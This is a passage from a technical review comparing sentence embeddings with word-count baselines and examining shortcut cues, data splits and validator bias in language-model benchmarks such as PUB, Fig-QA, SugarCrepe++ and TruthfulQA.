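In the same study, after training on part of LIMIT's queries, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which pools each text into one vector, answered all of those queries correctly but found only 6.8% of the relevant documents for the rest. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps one vector per token, found 99.8%. The two models differ in more than pooling, but Wikum and colleagues suggest that direct matching between query and document words is part of the reason. A single vector has to summarise everything a person likes before it is known which item a query will be about.

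Some papers do find that dimension matters. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to embeddings with too few dimensions. The easiest tenth of the queries needed 32 dimensions, and the hardest tenth needed 256. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives formulas that predict search performance from embedding dimension and model size. A longer embedding can help in practice even when it isn't mathematically necessary, for example by making a workable arrangement easier to find in training.

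The theorem and LIMIT have little bearing on Task 10. A search model has to return many different sets of documents, but a probe for a yes-or-no label needs only one direction in the embedding that separates the two groups, and even a short embedding can have one.

### The probe

An embedding may also lose to word counts because it gives the classifier fewer inputs with which to fit the training data. The bag of tokens has about 30,000 inputs, while S-BERT has 384 and BGE-Large has 1,024. With d inputs and a constant, a linear classifier can fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 training texts, except in special cases, such as when two texts are identical.

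The extra length of a word-count list matters less than it seems, because 384 inputs are enough to fit any labelling of the 16 to 32 training texts MTEB usually uses for a two-label task. With thousands of texts, a longer list might help, but only the columns for words in the training data count. Fitting the training texts also doesn't guarantee good answers on new ones.

The Task 10 scores from the pilot study don't follow the number of inputs closely either:

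| Representation | Inputs to the probe | Task 10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| S-BERT | 384 | 79.0 |
| BGE-Large | 1,024 | 77.9 |
| Angle | 1,024 | 87.6 |
| OpenAI-Large | 3,072 | 83.1 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 85.0 |
| Linq-Mistral | 4,096 | 96.2 |
| Bag of tokens | about 30,000 | 86.0 |

Angle and BGE-Large have the same number of inputs and parameters, but their scores differ by almost ten points. Angle also beats the bag of tokens with about a thirtieth as many inputs. So neither the length of an embedding nor the capacity it gives the probe can explain the losses by itself. Training is a more likely explanation, because it can differ between models of the same size.

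The probe could also fail to use helpful information in the embedding. Many embeddings have length 1, so the entries of a 1,024-number embedding have a typical size of 1/√1024, or about 0.03. Word counts are mostly 0, 1 or 2. A weight on an embedding entry must therefore be roughly 30 times as large to have the same effect as a weight on a word count, and logistic regression software usually penalises large weights by default. MTEB's limit of 100 training iterations may also stop the probe's training too early.

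The following tests would help distinguish a weak probe from a weak embedding. All should use the same training and test items as the original comparison.

| Test | Result if the probe is at fault | Result if the embedding is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the word counts to 1,024 numbers with a random projection | The word-count score drops to about the embedding's level | The word-count score stays well above it |
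| Rescale the embedding, tune the penalty and try a small neural network as the probe | The embedding catches up | The embedding still trails |
| Train a probe to tell from the embedding whether "some" or "not" occurs | Accuracy close to 100% | Accuracy clearly lower |

A random projection multiplies the list of counts by a fixed table of random numbers. This shortens the list and roughly preserves the distances between texts, without learning anything about language. If the compressed counts still beat BGE-Large, the number of inputs can't explain why word counts do better.

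The most direct test for Task 10 is to predict the cue words from the embedding. If a probe can recover both "some" and "not" from BGE-Large's embedding, but BGE-Large still scores 77.9 on the task, then the embedding contains the cue and the original probe didn't use it. Using a neural network as the probe requires more care, because it might compute an answer that isn't readily available in the embedding. Training it on shuffled labels would show how much it can memorise.

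### Search in specialised and growing collections

Search with cosine similarity or BM25 doesn't use a probe, so the probe can't be why an embedding loses there. BM25 beats modern embeddings on one search dataset, Touché-2020, and two studies from 2026 report larger tests.

*FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) presents a search benchmark built from US patents for mixtures such as paints, adhesives and medicines. For each query, a system has to find one passage among about a million. The other passages come from randomly chosen patents in one version and from the same branch of chemistry in a harder version. The table gives nDCG@10 on both versions, and on 1,500 queries from the harder one that GPT-4o reworded to share fewer words with the right passage.

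| System | Random passages | Related passages | Related passages, reworded queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.467 | 0.375 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3 Embedding (0.6B) | 0.265 | 0.232 | 0.123 |
| The same model, retrained on FormBench | 0.484 | 0.409 | 0.216 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 0.213 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

In FormBench, a language model wrote each query from the passage that answers it, so the two share many words. This favours BM25, which loses 77% of its score when the queries are reworded, while Qwen3 Embedding loses 48% and then scores higher. Some of these losses may come from the rewording making queries less precise, as nobody has independently checked that it keeps their meaning. FormBench therefore gives some evidence that BM25 works well for technical queries that use the documents' own vocabulary, but not that it is better at identifying the right chemistry.

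As in the Greek study, retraining raised Qwen3 Embedding above BM25 without changing its size or dimension. The training set had 44,413 queries, each with the right passage and a similar but wrong one. The skateboard example lacked such a near-miss when its negative was about an onion.

On the harder version, the four commercial models from OpenAI and Voyage score between 0.003 and 0.009, but these near-zero scores need cautious interpretation. Venugopal and colleagues attribute them to the models' narrow range of similarities. For text-embedding-3-large, the similarities of the best and hundredth-best results differ by only 0.096 on average, compared with 0.177 to 0.206 for the retrained models. On this account, the commercial models can identify the general field but can't distinguish similar passages.

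That may be part of the explanation, but the drop is suspiciously large. When related passages replace the random ones, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large ranks the right passage in its top 100 for 4% of queries, down from 57%. Qwen3 Embedding barely changes, going from 58% to 57%. On a separate collection of chemistry papers, the two models score close to each other, with 0.780 for text-embedding-3-large and 0.820 for Qwen3 Embedding.

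Some of the errors that Venugopal and colleagues print also look odd. For a question about scuff-resistant paint, the right passage was in patent 11,230,645, but the OpenAI model's top result came from patent 11,230,654, on coated calcium carbonate. For a question about car coolant, it returned a patent on oil wells, numbered one higher than the right patent. For a third question, it returned the passage directly before the right one. An indexing error that attached some embeddings to the wrong passages could produce this pattern. Until someone rebuilds the index and repeats the test, the near-zero scores are weak evidence about the models.

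*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how results change as a collection grows, using 500 questions about a fictional company's documents. The researchers kept the relevant documents and a set of misleading ones fixed, and added up to half a million others. A language model answered each question from the five best passages and was scored on how correct and complete its answers were.

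| Documents | BM25 | Qwen3 Embedding (0.6B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 16.6 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 20.7 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 19.2 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 20.6 |

BM25 beats the embedding at every collection size, so the growth of the collection isn't the reason it wins. Its lead widens by about four points as the collection grows to 21,614 documents, then stays roughly the same. The crossover in the study's title is between BM25 and an AI agent that browses the files. The agent leads slightly in the smallest collections but drops to 30.7 in the largest. Wang and colleagues tested only one small embedding model, and a larger or specially trained one might do better.

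Larger collections contain more passages that resemble the right one. In FormBench, increasing the number of random passages from about 23,000 to 749,000 lowered Qwen3 Embedding's score by 45%, from 0.518 to 0.285. Retraining the model on near-misses reduced this drop to 31%. Such training thus seems to help most when a collection contains many similar passages.

### The same model as an embedder and as a writer

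An embedding may fail because the underlying language model lacks the relevant information, or because that information is not kept in the single vector. Sun and colleagues suspect the second is common. The contrastive training that turns a generative model into an embedding model may improve how it handles surface meaning without preserving everything it could infer about implied meaning.

Weller and colleagues gave the generative model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT in a single prompt, and it answered every query correctly. Gemini Embedding found only 33.7% of the relevant documents in its top two. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and their tasks differed. The generative model could compare each query with the full text of every document, while the embedding model had to compute its document vectors without access to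 the queries.

In the FormBench study, Venugopal and colleagues first trained the embedding model Nomic to fill in missing words in about 800 million tokens of patent text. Its search score fell from 0.147 to 0.008. Contrastive training then raised it to 0.367, the same score the model reached with contrastive training alone. The model could still learn the task when its vectors were almost useless for search, so a very low embedding score doesn't show that a network has lost the underlying abilities.

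The pilot study contains a similar hint. Linq-Mistral scores much higher than E5-Mistral on Task 10, although both started from Mistral 7B. A model trained from Mistral 7B can therefore produce vectors that support the task, so a limit of the original model doesn't explain E5-Mistral's lower score. It is unclear whether Linq-Mistral's training preserved a distinction that Mistral 7B already made or taught it a new one.

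A direct answer would require scores for one model as both a generator and an embedding model. Sun and colleagues report no scores for generative models, and there seem to be no published scores from 2025 or 2026 that make this comparison on the PUB tasks. One could test this on Task 10 by prompting Mistral 7B for an answer, training a probe on its internal token vectors, and training the same probe on the embeddings of E5-Mistral. If the first two tests gave high accuracy and the third gave low accuracy, the conversion to an embedding would be the likely cause. If all three gave low accuracy, the original model would probably lack the distinction too.

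The prompt should include the same labelled examples that the probes learn from. Without them, the model would have to guess, as PUB's human evaluators did, whether "some" should count as "not all".

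## Tasks on which shared words point to the wrong answer

Counting words works on Task 10 of PUB because certain words go with certain labels, but it fails on Task 6. In each Task 6 item, one speaker makes a claim, and another replies "yes" and continues with a figure of speech that makes the reply either sincere or sarcastic. In the pilot study by Sun and colleagues, the bag of tokens scores 12.5%, compared with 51.0% for random guessing. Ten of the fourteen embedding models, including all eight encoders, also score below 50%. The best model, E5-Mistral, reaches 69.0%.

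A score far below chance is more informative than a score at chance. Guessing would score close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points if the test set has 400 items, as the scores suggest. The bag-of-tokens probe scores 12.5%, which is then fifteen standard deviations below chance and too low to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would give 87.5%, so the word counts contain a lot of information about the label, but the probe has learned to use it the wrong way round.

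### Metaphors in pairs

The items come from Fig-QA, a dataset of minimal pairs introduced in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022). The two items in a minimal pair share nearly all their words but have different correct answers. For each pair, crowd workers wrote two metaphors with the same beginning and opposite meanings, plus a literal interpretation of each. "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" means she is committed, and "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood" means she isn't. Liu and colleagues removed unusable sentences by hand and kept 10,256 metaphors.

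In the original task, a model reads one metaphor and picks one of the two interpretations. Ten volunteers got 94.4% right. The largest version of GPT-3 got 68.4% without training on the task, and RoBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, got 90.3% after training.

Scoring the pairs together can also identify a model that ignores the metaphor and always picks the more plausible-sounding interpretation. Such a model gives both members of a pair the same answer, so it gets 50% of the items right, the same as guessing. But if a pair counts only when both answers are right, the model scores 0%, whereas guessing would score 25%. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-style models dropped sharply under this stricter scoring, while people's scores changed least. For GPT-3, the probability of an interpretation given the metaphor correlated at 0.74 with its probability without the metaphor. Training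 reduced this correlation to 0.42.

### Why the bag of tokens scores 12.5%

Sravanthi and colleagues turned Fig-QA into a sarcasm task by combining the interpretations with the metaphors. One of Fig-QA's pairs compares a meteor's brightness to New York City and to coal, which allows four combinations:

| Item | Claim | Figurative reply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The meteor was very bright | as bright as New York City | sincere |
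| B | The meteor was very bright | as bright as coal | sarcastic |
| C | The meteor was not bright at all | as bright as New York City | sarcastic |
| D | The meteor was not bright at all | as bright as coal | sincere |

Suppose a probe learns from item A and is tested on item B, which is identical except that it has "coal" in place of "New York City". A rare word in both items, such as "meteor", may occur nowhere else in the training data, so its weight depends entirely on item A and pushes towards that item's label, "sincere". If "coal" never occurs in the training data, it has no weight. The probe then gives item B the same label, which is wrong.

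More training items from the same group make this worse. Let s be the constant plus the total weight of the words that all four items share. Let v be the weight of "very", n the total weight of "not at all", y that of "New York City" and c that of "coal". With positive values for "sincere", the four results are:

z(A) = s + v + y, z(B) = s + v + c, z(C) = s + n + y, z(D) = s + n + c

Therefore z(A) + z(D) = z(B) + z(C). The correct labels require the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, so no weights can label all four items correctly. A probe that labels any three correctly must get the fourth wrong. For example, if it labels A, B and D correctly, then z(C) = z(A) + z(D) − z(B) is positive, so it gets C wrong.

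This explains a score below chance only if items from the same group were divided between the training and test data. Sun and colleagues don't report how they split the data, so this is an inference. PUB sets aside only 20 example items per task, so they must have made a training set themselves. All the Task 6 scores, including the two baselines', are multiples of 0.25% after rounding, which fits a single test on 400 items, a fifth of the 2,000 available.

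Suppose that each item has one twin with the opposite label, that a share p of the test items have their twin in the training set, and that the probe copies the twin's label. On the other test items it guesses, so its accuracy is:

accuracy = 0.5 · (1 − p)

A random split with four fifths of the items in training gives p ≈ 0.8 and an accuracy of 10%. The observed 12.5% corresponds to p = 0.75 and is within sampling error for 400 items. If PUB kept all four combinations for each pair, the expected score would be lower.

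Task 5 supports this explanation. It also comes from Fig-QA but involves no probe, and the bag of tokens scores 51.0% on it. So the wording of the metaphors doesn't by itself lead the bag of tokens to the wrong answer, and its low score on Task 6 probably comes from training on near-copies with the opposite label. Assigning whole groups to either the training or the test set would test this. If this explanation is right, the bag of tokens should then score about 50%.

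The low score also implies that the probe was trained on most of the data. With MTEB's usual 16 to 32 training texts, hardly any test item would have had a twin in the training set, and the bag of tokens would have scored close to 50%. Task 1's scores are also consistent with a test set of a fifth of the items. If the probe was trained on most of the data there too, a shortage of training examples doesn't explain why word counts reach only 81.2% on that task.

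A model can score near 50% on this task without guessing. Jasper scores 49.8%, but an embedding that preserved the general topic and missed the difference between "New York City" and "coal" would score around 10%, so Jasper probably tells many of the pairs apart and copies the wrong label on many others. For the same reason, E5-Mistral's 69.0% may understate what it could do with a better split. S-BERT, at 34.0%, behaves much more like a word counter.

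People agree almost perfectly with the Task 6 labels, but the larger generative models that Sravanthi and colleagues tested scored about 13 points lower on this task than on Task 5. Those models saw at most three examples, so twins in a training set can't be the cause of the gap. Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters often mistook figurative agreement for sarcasm, as when someone called a book "a fun little jog" to agree that it was an entertaining read.

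Task 9 penalizes word matching more directly, because its hint explains why the wrong meaning is wrong and so repeats words from the wrong option. As a result, the bag of tokens, which involves no training, scores 32.7%. Two of the fourteen models, S-BERT (39.0%) and GTE-Qwen (48.5%), also score below 50%.

### Is the metaphor the hard part?

Low scores on figurative language could mean that models don't understand metaphors. To test this, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, had a language model, Command R+, replace each metaphorical sentence in five inference datasets, including Fig-QA, with a literal paraphrase. Seven generative models with 4 to 72 billion parameters then judged both versions. If metaphors were the main obstacle, the models should do better on the literal versions.

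On Fig-QA, with prompts that set out the reasoning steps, the four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored 1.5 to 7.3 points higher on the literal version than on the metaphorical one. The three larger models scored 1.7 to 4.7 points lower on the literal version, with Llama-3.3-70B falling from 89.5% to 85.5%. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama-3.3-70B scored 89.9% with metaphors and 86.3% without.

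Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that shared words and sentence length affect performance more than the presence of a metaphor does. In four of the five datasets, items were created by replacing a few words of a sentence, so the two sentences in an item overlap heavily. A full rewrite removes much of this overlap, which could explain why accuracy falls. But the rewriting may also have changed what some sentences mean while the labels stayed the same, and a model that understood the new sentence would then lose points for a correct answer. Still, the results count against the idea that metaphor itself makes these tests difficult for the larger models.

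### Captions that swap words

Researchers who test models on images and text have also tried to make word counting useless, and their experience shows that a test designed to remove one cue can introduce another.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is trained contrastively to match photos with their captions. In 2023, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP and similar models on a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. Each item in the first two parts pairs a photo with two captions made of the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so a system that ignores word order can only guess and would average 50%. CLIP scored about 59% on relations and 62% on attributes. They concluded that such models treat captions much like bags of words, and blamed contrastive training because a model rarely needs word order to tell unrelated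 captions apart.

Retraining CLIP with word-swapped captions as negatives raised its score on relations to about 81%, which looked like progress in understanding word order.

Later in 2023, Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues found a flaw in ARO and several similar tests. A reader can reject a wrong caption without seeing the photo if it describes something implausible, such as grass eating a horse. Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions to two text-only models, one that judged grammar and one that judged plausibility, and these matched or beat CLIP-style models. ARO had removed the word-count cue but added a plausibility cue. The retrained CLIP could therefore have improved by learning to avoid odd captions, and its gains were smaller on SugarCrepe, the replacement that Hsieh's team built.

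SugarCrepe used ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible wrong captions, then selected items so that text-only models no longer had an advantage. But few sentences make sense with their nouns exchanged, so most of the wrong captions replace or add a word instead. If a photo shows a dog and the wrong caption mentions a cat, a model can reject that caption by matching individual words to objects in the photo. Only the swapped captions, a minority of the items, still require word order. Removing the text-only advantage thus brought back some of the cue that ARO was designed to exclude. Readers can learn little about a model's use of word order from its overall SugarCrepe score unless the results for swaps are listed separately.

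### Anchor, paraphrase and distractor

A later version, SugarCrepe++, gives each photo a second correct caption in different words. This makes it possible to test text models without the photo, by checking whether they place the two correct captions closer together than either is to the wrong one. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, did so in June 2026. One of their items shows the difficulty:

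- Anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- Distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

The cosine similarity between word counts is 0.90 for the anchor and the distractor, but only about 0.34 for the anchor and the paraphrase. In another item, the anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" and the distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so their cosine is 1.

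For an anchor a, a paraphrase p and a distractor x, the test compares distances D between embeddings scaled to length 1:

D(u, v) = √(2 − 2 · cos(u, v))

success rate = share of triplets with D(a, p) < min( D(a, x), D(p, x) )

If the three distances were in random order, the anchor and the paraphrase would be the closest pair 33.3% of the time. A success rate below this chance level means that shared words are making the wrong texts look closer.

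Rizwan and colleagues applied the test to every layer of several models and compared three kinds of training. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 that had only learned to predict the next word, and the same models after further training to follow instructions. They also tested two contrastively trained embedding models from 2025, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a Gemma-based model called KaLM. The test used the 4,752 triplets from SugarCrepe++ and 125,000 from CounterFact, a collection of statements about people and places.

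Models trained only to predict the next word often confuse the paraphrase with the distractor, especially around the middle layers. Instruction training changes little in the first half of the network. It raises the success rate in the second half, but failures on SugarCrepe++ remain common there. The embedding models do much better on CounterFact, where they are almost perfect.

That near-perfect result is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In one CounterFact triplet, a model can identify the paraphrase just by matching the name, because the anchor and the paraphrase are both about Justin Fleming, while the distractor has the same wording as the anchor but is about Andrew Durante.

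SugarCrepe++ is harder for the embedding models. They do best when the distractor changes the main object and struggle when it changes only a property or a relation, for example from "open" to "closed" or from "inside" to "outside". One would expect this pattern if training had taught them which words identify a topic and much less about how the words combine.

Someone searching for photos of parked motorcycles may be happy to get both the indoor and the outdoor one, but such a failure matters more when a score is supposed to measure whether two texts agree. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with BERTScore, which compares the token vectors of two texts and is a common way to rate automatic summaries. For each document, they had a language model write a text that reused much of the wording without summarising the content. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary in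 64% of cases. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

### Language models as validators

Minimal pairs only work if people agree on which answer is right, so benchmark developers have the pairs checked. The Fig-QA team did this by hand, but using language models is cheaper. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, November 2026) examines what happens when language models check the pairs instead.

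The study uses pairs of sentences that test grammar, one intended to be acceptable and the other not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Tang and Qu took 348 English pairs from the BLiMP benchmark, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. Three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, then validated all the pairs twice, once by choosing the better sentence and once by rating each sentence separately.

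Validators are meant to find bad pairs, those for which at most half of the judges preferred the intended sentence. When choosing between the English sentences, a single human judge found 47% of the bad pairs and the validators found 9% to 20%, though these rates are imprecise because there were only 19 bad pairs. The validators agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of all the English pairs, and a panel of five people agreed with the other judges on 93.4%. Since about 95% of the labels are fine, a validator that nearly always agrees with the benchmark scores well on agreement but finds few errors.

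The validators' false alarms are the greater problem. Tang and Qu had ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, take the tests and looked only at pairs whose labels most people supported. They then computed:

gap = accuracy on flagged pairs − accuracy on the other pairs

The gap was −18.9 points (95% interval −22.1 to −15.8) for the main validator, Gemini with separate ratings, and it was negative for all 70 combinations of a tested model and a validator. In one French pair, eleven of twelve native speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for oil, acrylic and watercolour paints. All seven validators (the three models in both modes, plus a majority vote) rejected that label, and only two of the ten tested models got the pair right.

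A language model used as a validator tends to reject the pairs that other language models get wrong. Deleting the rejected pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. On the French data, this filtering removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had labels that the judges didn't support.

Part of the gap arises because some pairs are hard for everyone. Models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single human judge rejected, and 21.7 points lower on pairs that a majority of three judges rejected. The validators' gaps were always larger than the single judge's. They were larger than the three judges' gap only when the validators chose between sentences, and about equal to it when the validators rated sentences separately. In a replication on 756 Dutch pairs, with all prompts and criteria fixed in advance, the main validator's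 gap was −13.4 points.

Tang and Qu studied grammar, but the same selection could affect tests of implied meaning. Liu and colleagues found that models often misread metaphors like "as bubbly as still water", where the first association suggests the wrong meaning. A language model used to validate Fig-QA might reject these items, and the remaining ones would be easier to solve by word association.

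The filter changed the order of at most two of the 45 pairs of models. Validation by language models is therefore more of a problem for claims about how close models are to human performance than for comparisons between models.

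## Word cues and missing inputs in tests of language models and safety classifiers

Researchers have also tested whether generative models and safety classifiers depend on word cues. Some replace the model with a method that counts words. Others withhold an input that the task should require, such as the question or the picture, and measure how much of the score remains.

### Benchmark answers from word sequences

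Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained logistic regression to predict the answers of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. These cover causal, legal, moral and spatial reasoning, among other abilities, and each uses the same few options throughout, such as "true" and "false". The classifier received counts of single words and two-word sequences, or alternatively statistics on readability and vocabulary. Because the benchmarks differ in their number of options, the study reports Cohen's kappa:

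κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Pacchiardi and colleagues highlight a benchmark when κ is above 0.2, which corresponds to 60% accuracy with two equally common labels. A bag of tokens reaches 81.2% accuracy on PUB's Task 1, or a κ of 0.62 by the same conversion.

κ was fairly high on some of the 19 benchmarks and close to zero or negative on others. Counts of words or word pieces were the best inputs on ten benchmarks, including CLadder (cause and effect), ProntoQA (chains of deduction) and SpaceNLI (spatial inference), though they didn't necessarily predict the answers well. Giving less weight to words that occur in many items usually lowered κ, as one would expect if the cues are common words, like "some" and "not" in Task 10.

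Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether language models use such cues by dividing the test items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then comparing the accuracy of 44 models on the two groups. A model that relies on the same cues should do better on the first group. Many models did on benchmarks where the classifier scored well, but some showed no gap on these benchmarks, and others showed a large gap on benchmarks where the classifier did poorly. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Even a consistent gap could arise because items with typical wording are also easier in other ways.

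### Answering without the question

A more direct test for multiple choice is to show a model the options and hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) with four models and three datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 points.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's own training set where one existed. Otherwise they trained it on half of the test set and tested it on the other half. The last column gives the accuracies converted to κ.

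| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro (image and question both hidden) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |

GoldenSwag is a corrected selection from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Its developers reduced the accuracy that models reach without the question when they are only prompted, not trained. But a trained model can infer more about the correct answer from the options in GoldenSwag than from those in HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to increase the number per question from four to ten. This lowers the accuracy of guessing but raises κ from 0.19 to 0.34, probably because options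 written by a language model differ in style from those written by people.

These accuracies show how much the right options differ from the wrong ones, but an untrained model may not detect all of those differences. Qwen3-4B, prompted without training, scores only 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that could use the cues may still rely on the question when the question is provided.

Chandak and colleagues propose hiding the options instead. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer matches a reference answer. They tested both methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program can verify answers exactly, and measured each method's agreement with the true grades by Scott's π, which has the same scale as κ. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model got credit for problems it couldn't solve without the options. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with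 a checking model of 1.7 billion parameters.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without multiple-choice options. Multiple choice remained a good guide to performance if the models reasoned before seeing the options. If they reasoned afterwards, they could work backwards from the options or eliminate unlikely ones. According to a later summary of the paper, making the wrong options harder doesn't reliably solve this problem.

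### When a model infers the question

A model that picks the correct answer without seeing the question may be relying on a superficial cue, or it may have worked out what the question was. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question correctly.

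Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models that can write out their reasoning before answering. When given only the answer options, every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was missing, compared with at least 25 when it was present.

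They then classified 180 reasoning traces from three of the models on ARC. In some traces the models relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess had the same meaning as the real question in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered wrongly.

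This is reasonable evidence that options-only accuracy overstates how much models rely on shallow cues. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a written trace may not reflect how the model chose its answer, and that a model trained on the benchmark could have memorized the question rather than inferred it from the options.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice benchmarks, builds this distinction into its test for shortcuts. It gives three strong models only the answer options and has them pick an answer and guess the question. The toolkit flags an item if the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. The best language model for judging the match agreed with people on 82% of items. BenchMarker also searches the web for copies of each item and checks the item against 19 rules that teachers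 use when writing exam questions.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models solved 83% of items without being given the question, but BenchMarker flags only 6% of the benchmark's items. It flags 31% of items in HellaSwag and 12% in MMLU.

The low number for TruthfulQA makes sense because its answers often reveal the question. If one option is that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system and the other is that you grow watermelons in your stomach, anyone who knows the facts can choose correctly without reading the question. But the rule can also miss shortcuts. If a model guesses the question correctly but still chooses its answer by the wording, BenchMarker won't flag the item.

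Balepur and colleagues also ranked ten models on twelve benchmarks before and after removing flagged items. Removing items with shortcuts did not change the ranking, but removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than removing random items did.

### Six surface features in TruthfulQA

A classifier that can't infer a question at all can show whether TruthfulQA's wording gives away answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built one for the two-option version, which its developers had released after others found shortcuts in the original. It has 790 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The classifier is a logistic regression on six features of each answer:

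- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the share of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the share of distinct words among all words

It classifies 68.9% of the answers correctly, with both answers to a question always kept together in either the training or the test data. Its AUROC (the same measure as the ROC-AUC in the ISOT tests, where guessing gives 0.5) is 0.715. Removing the two negation features lowers the AUROC to 0.592.

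Negation is only partly a flaw here, because the questions are about misconceptions and the truth is often that something doesn't happen. But a model that simply prefers negative answers would score well on this test and do badly where the true answer is positive.

Namjoo and colleagues found a much stronger cue in HaluEval QA, which tests whether models recognise invented answers. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the six features reach an AUROC of 0.973. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 items were copied from HaluEval QA. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge, the AUROC is only 0.509.

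Their pruning algorithm, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs that most strengthen the cues. For pair i, let Δᵢf be the value of feature f in the correct answer minus its value in the incorrect one, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Let βf be the feature's weight in the classifier. The pair's score is:

bᵢ = Σ |βf| · |Δᵢf|, over the features whose difference has the same sign as in the dataset as a whole

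Suppose correct answers generally contain more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for length. A pair with differences of +1.5 in negations and −0.5 in length scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, because only the negations follow the pattern. A pair with differences of −1.5 and +0.5 scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because only the length does. The first pair is a likely candidate for removal, while the second is useful to keep because its negations point to the wrong answer.

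The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, and repeats this until the AUROC is at most 0.53. It then tries putting each removed pair back and keeps those that don't raise the AUROC above this limit. The algorithm has to recalculate the scores after every removal to reach the limit. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once, no cut-off brought the AUROC below 0.58.

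The next table compares the resulting set of 476 pairs with random selections and with the selection made by AFLite, an older filter that removes the items easiest to predict from embeddings. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between 14 models' rankings on the smaller set and on the full set.

| Selection | Pairs | AUROC of the six features | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
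| Full set | 790 | 0.715 | 1 |
| Random | 476 | 0.715 | 0.945 |
| AFLite | 476 | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Audit-Prune | 476 | 0.528 | 0.915 |

The ranking stays fairly similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.827, so roughly eight of the 91 pairs of models change order. Some of these changes come from having fewer items, since 8% of random selections agreed even less with the full ranking. But the models range from distilgpt2, a very small model from 2019, to Qwen2.5-14B, so we can't infer how the strongest current models would be reordered.

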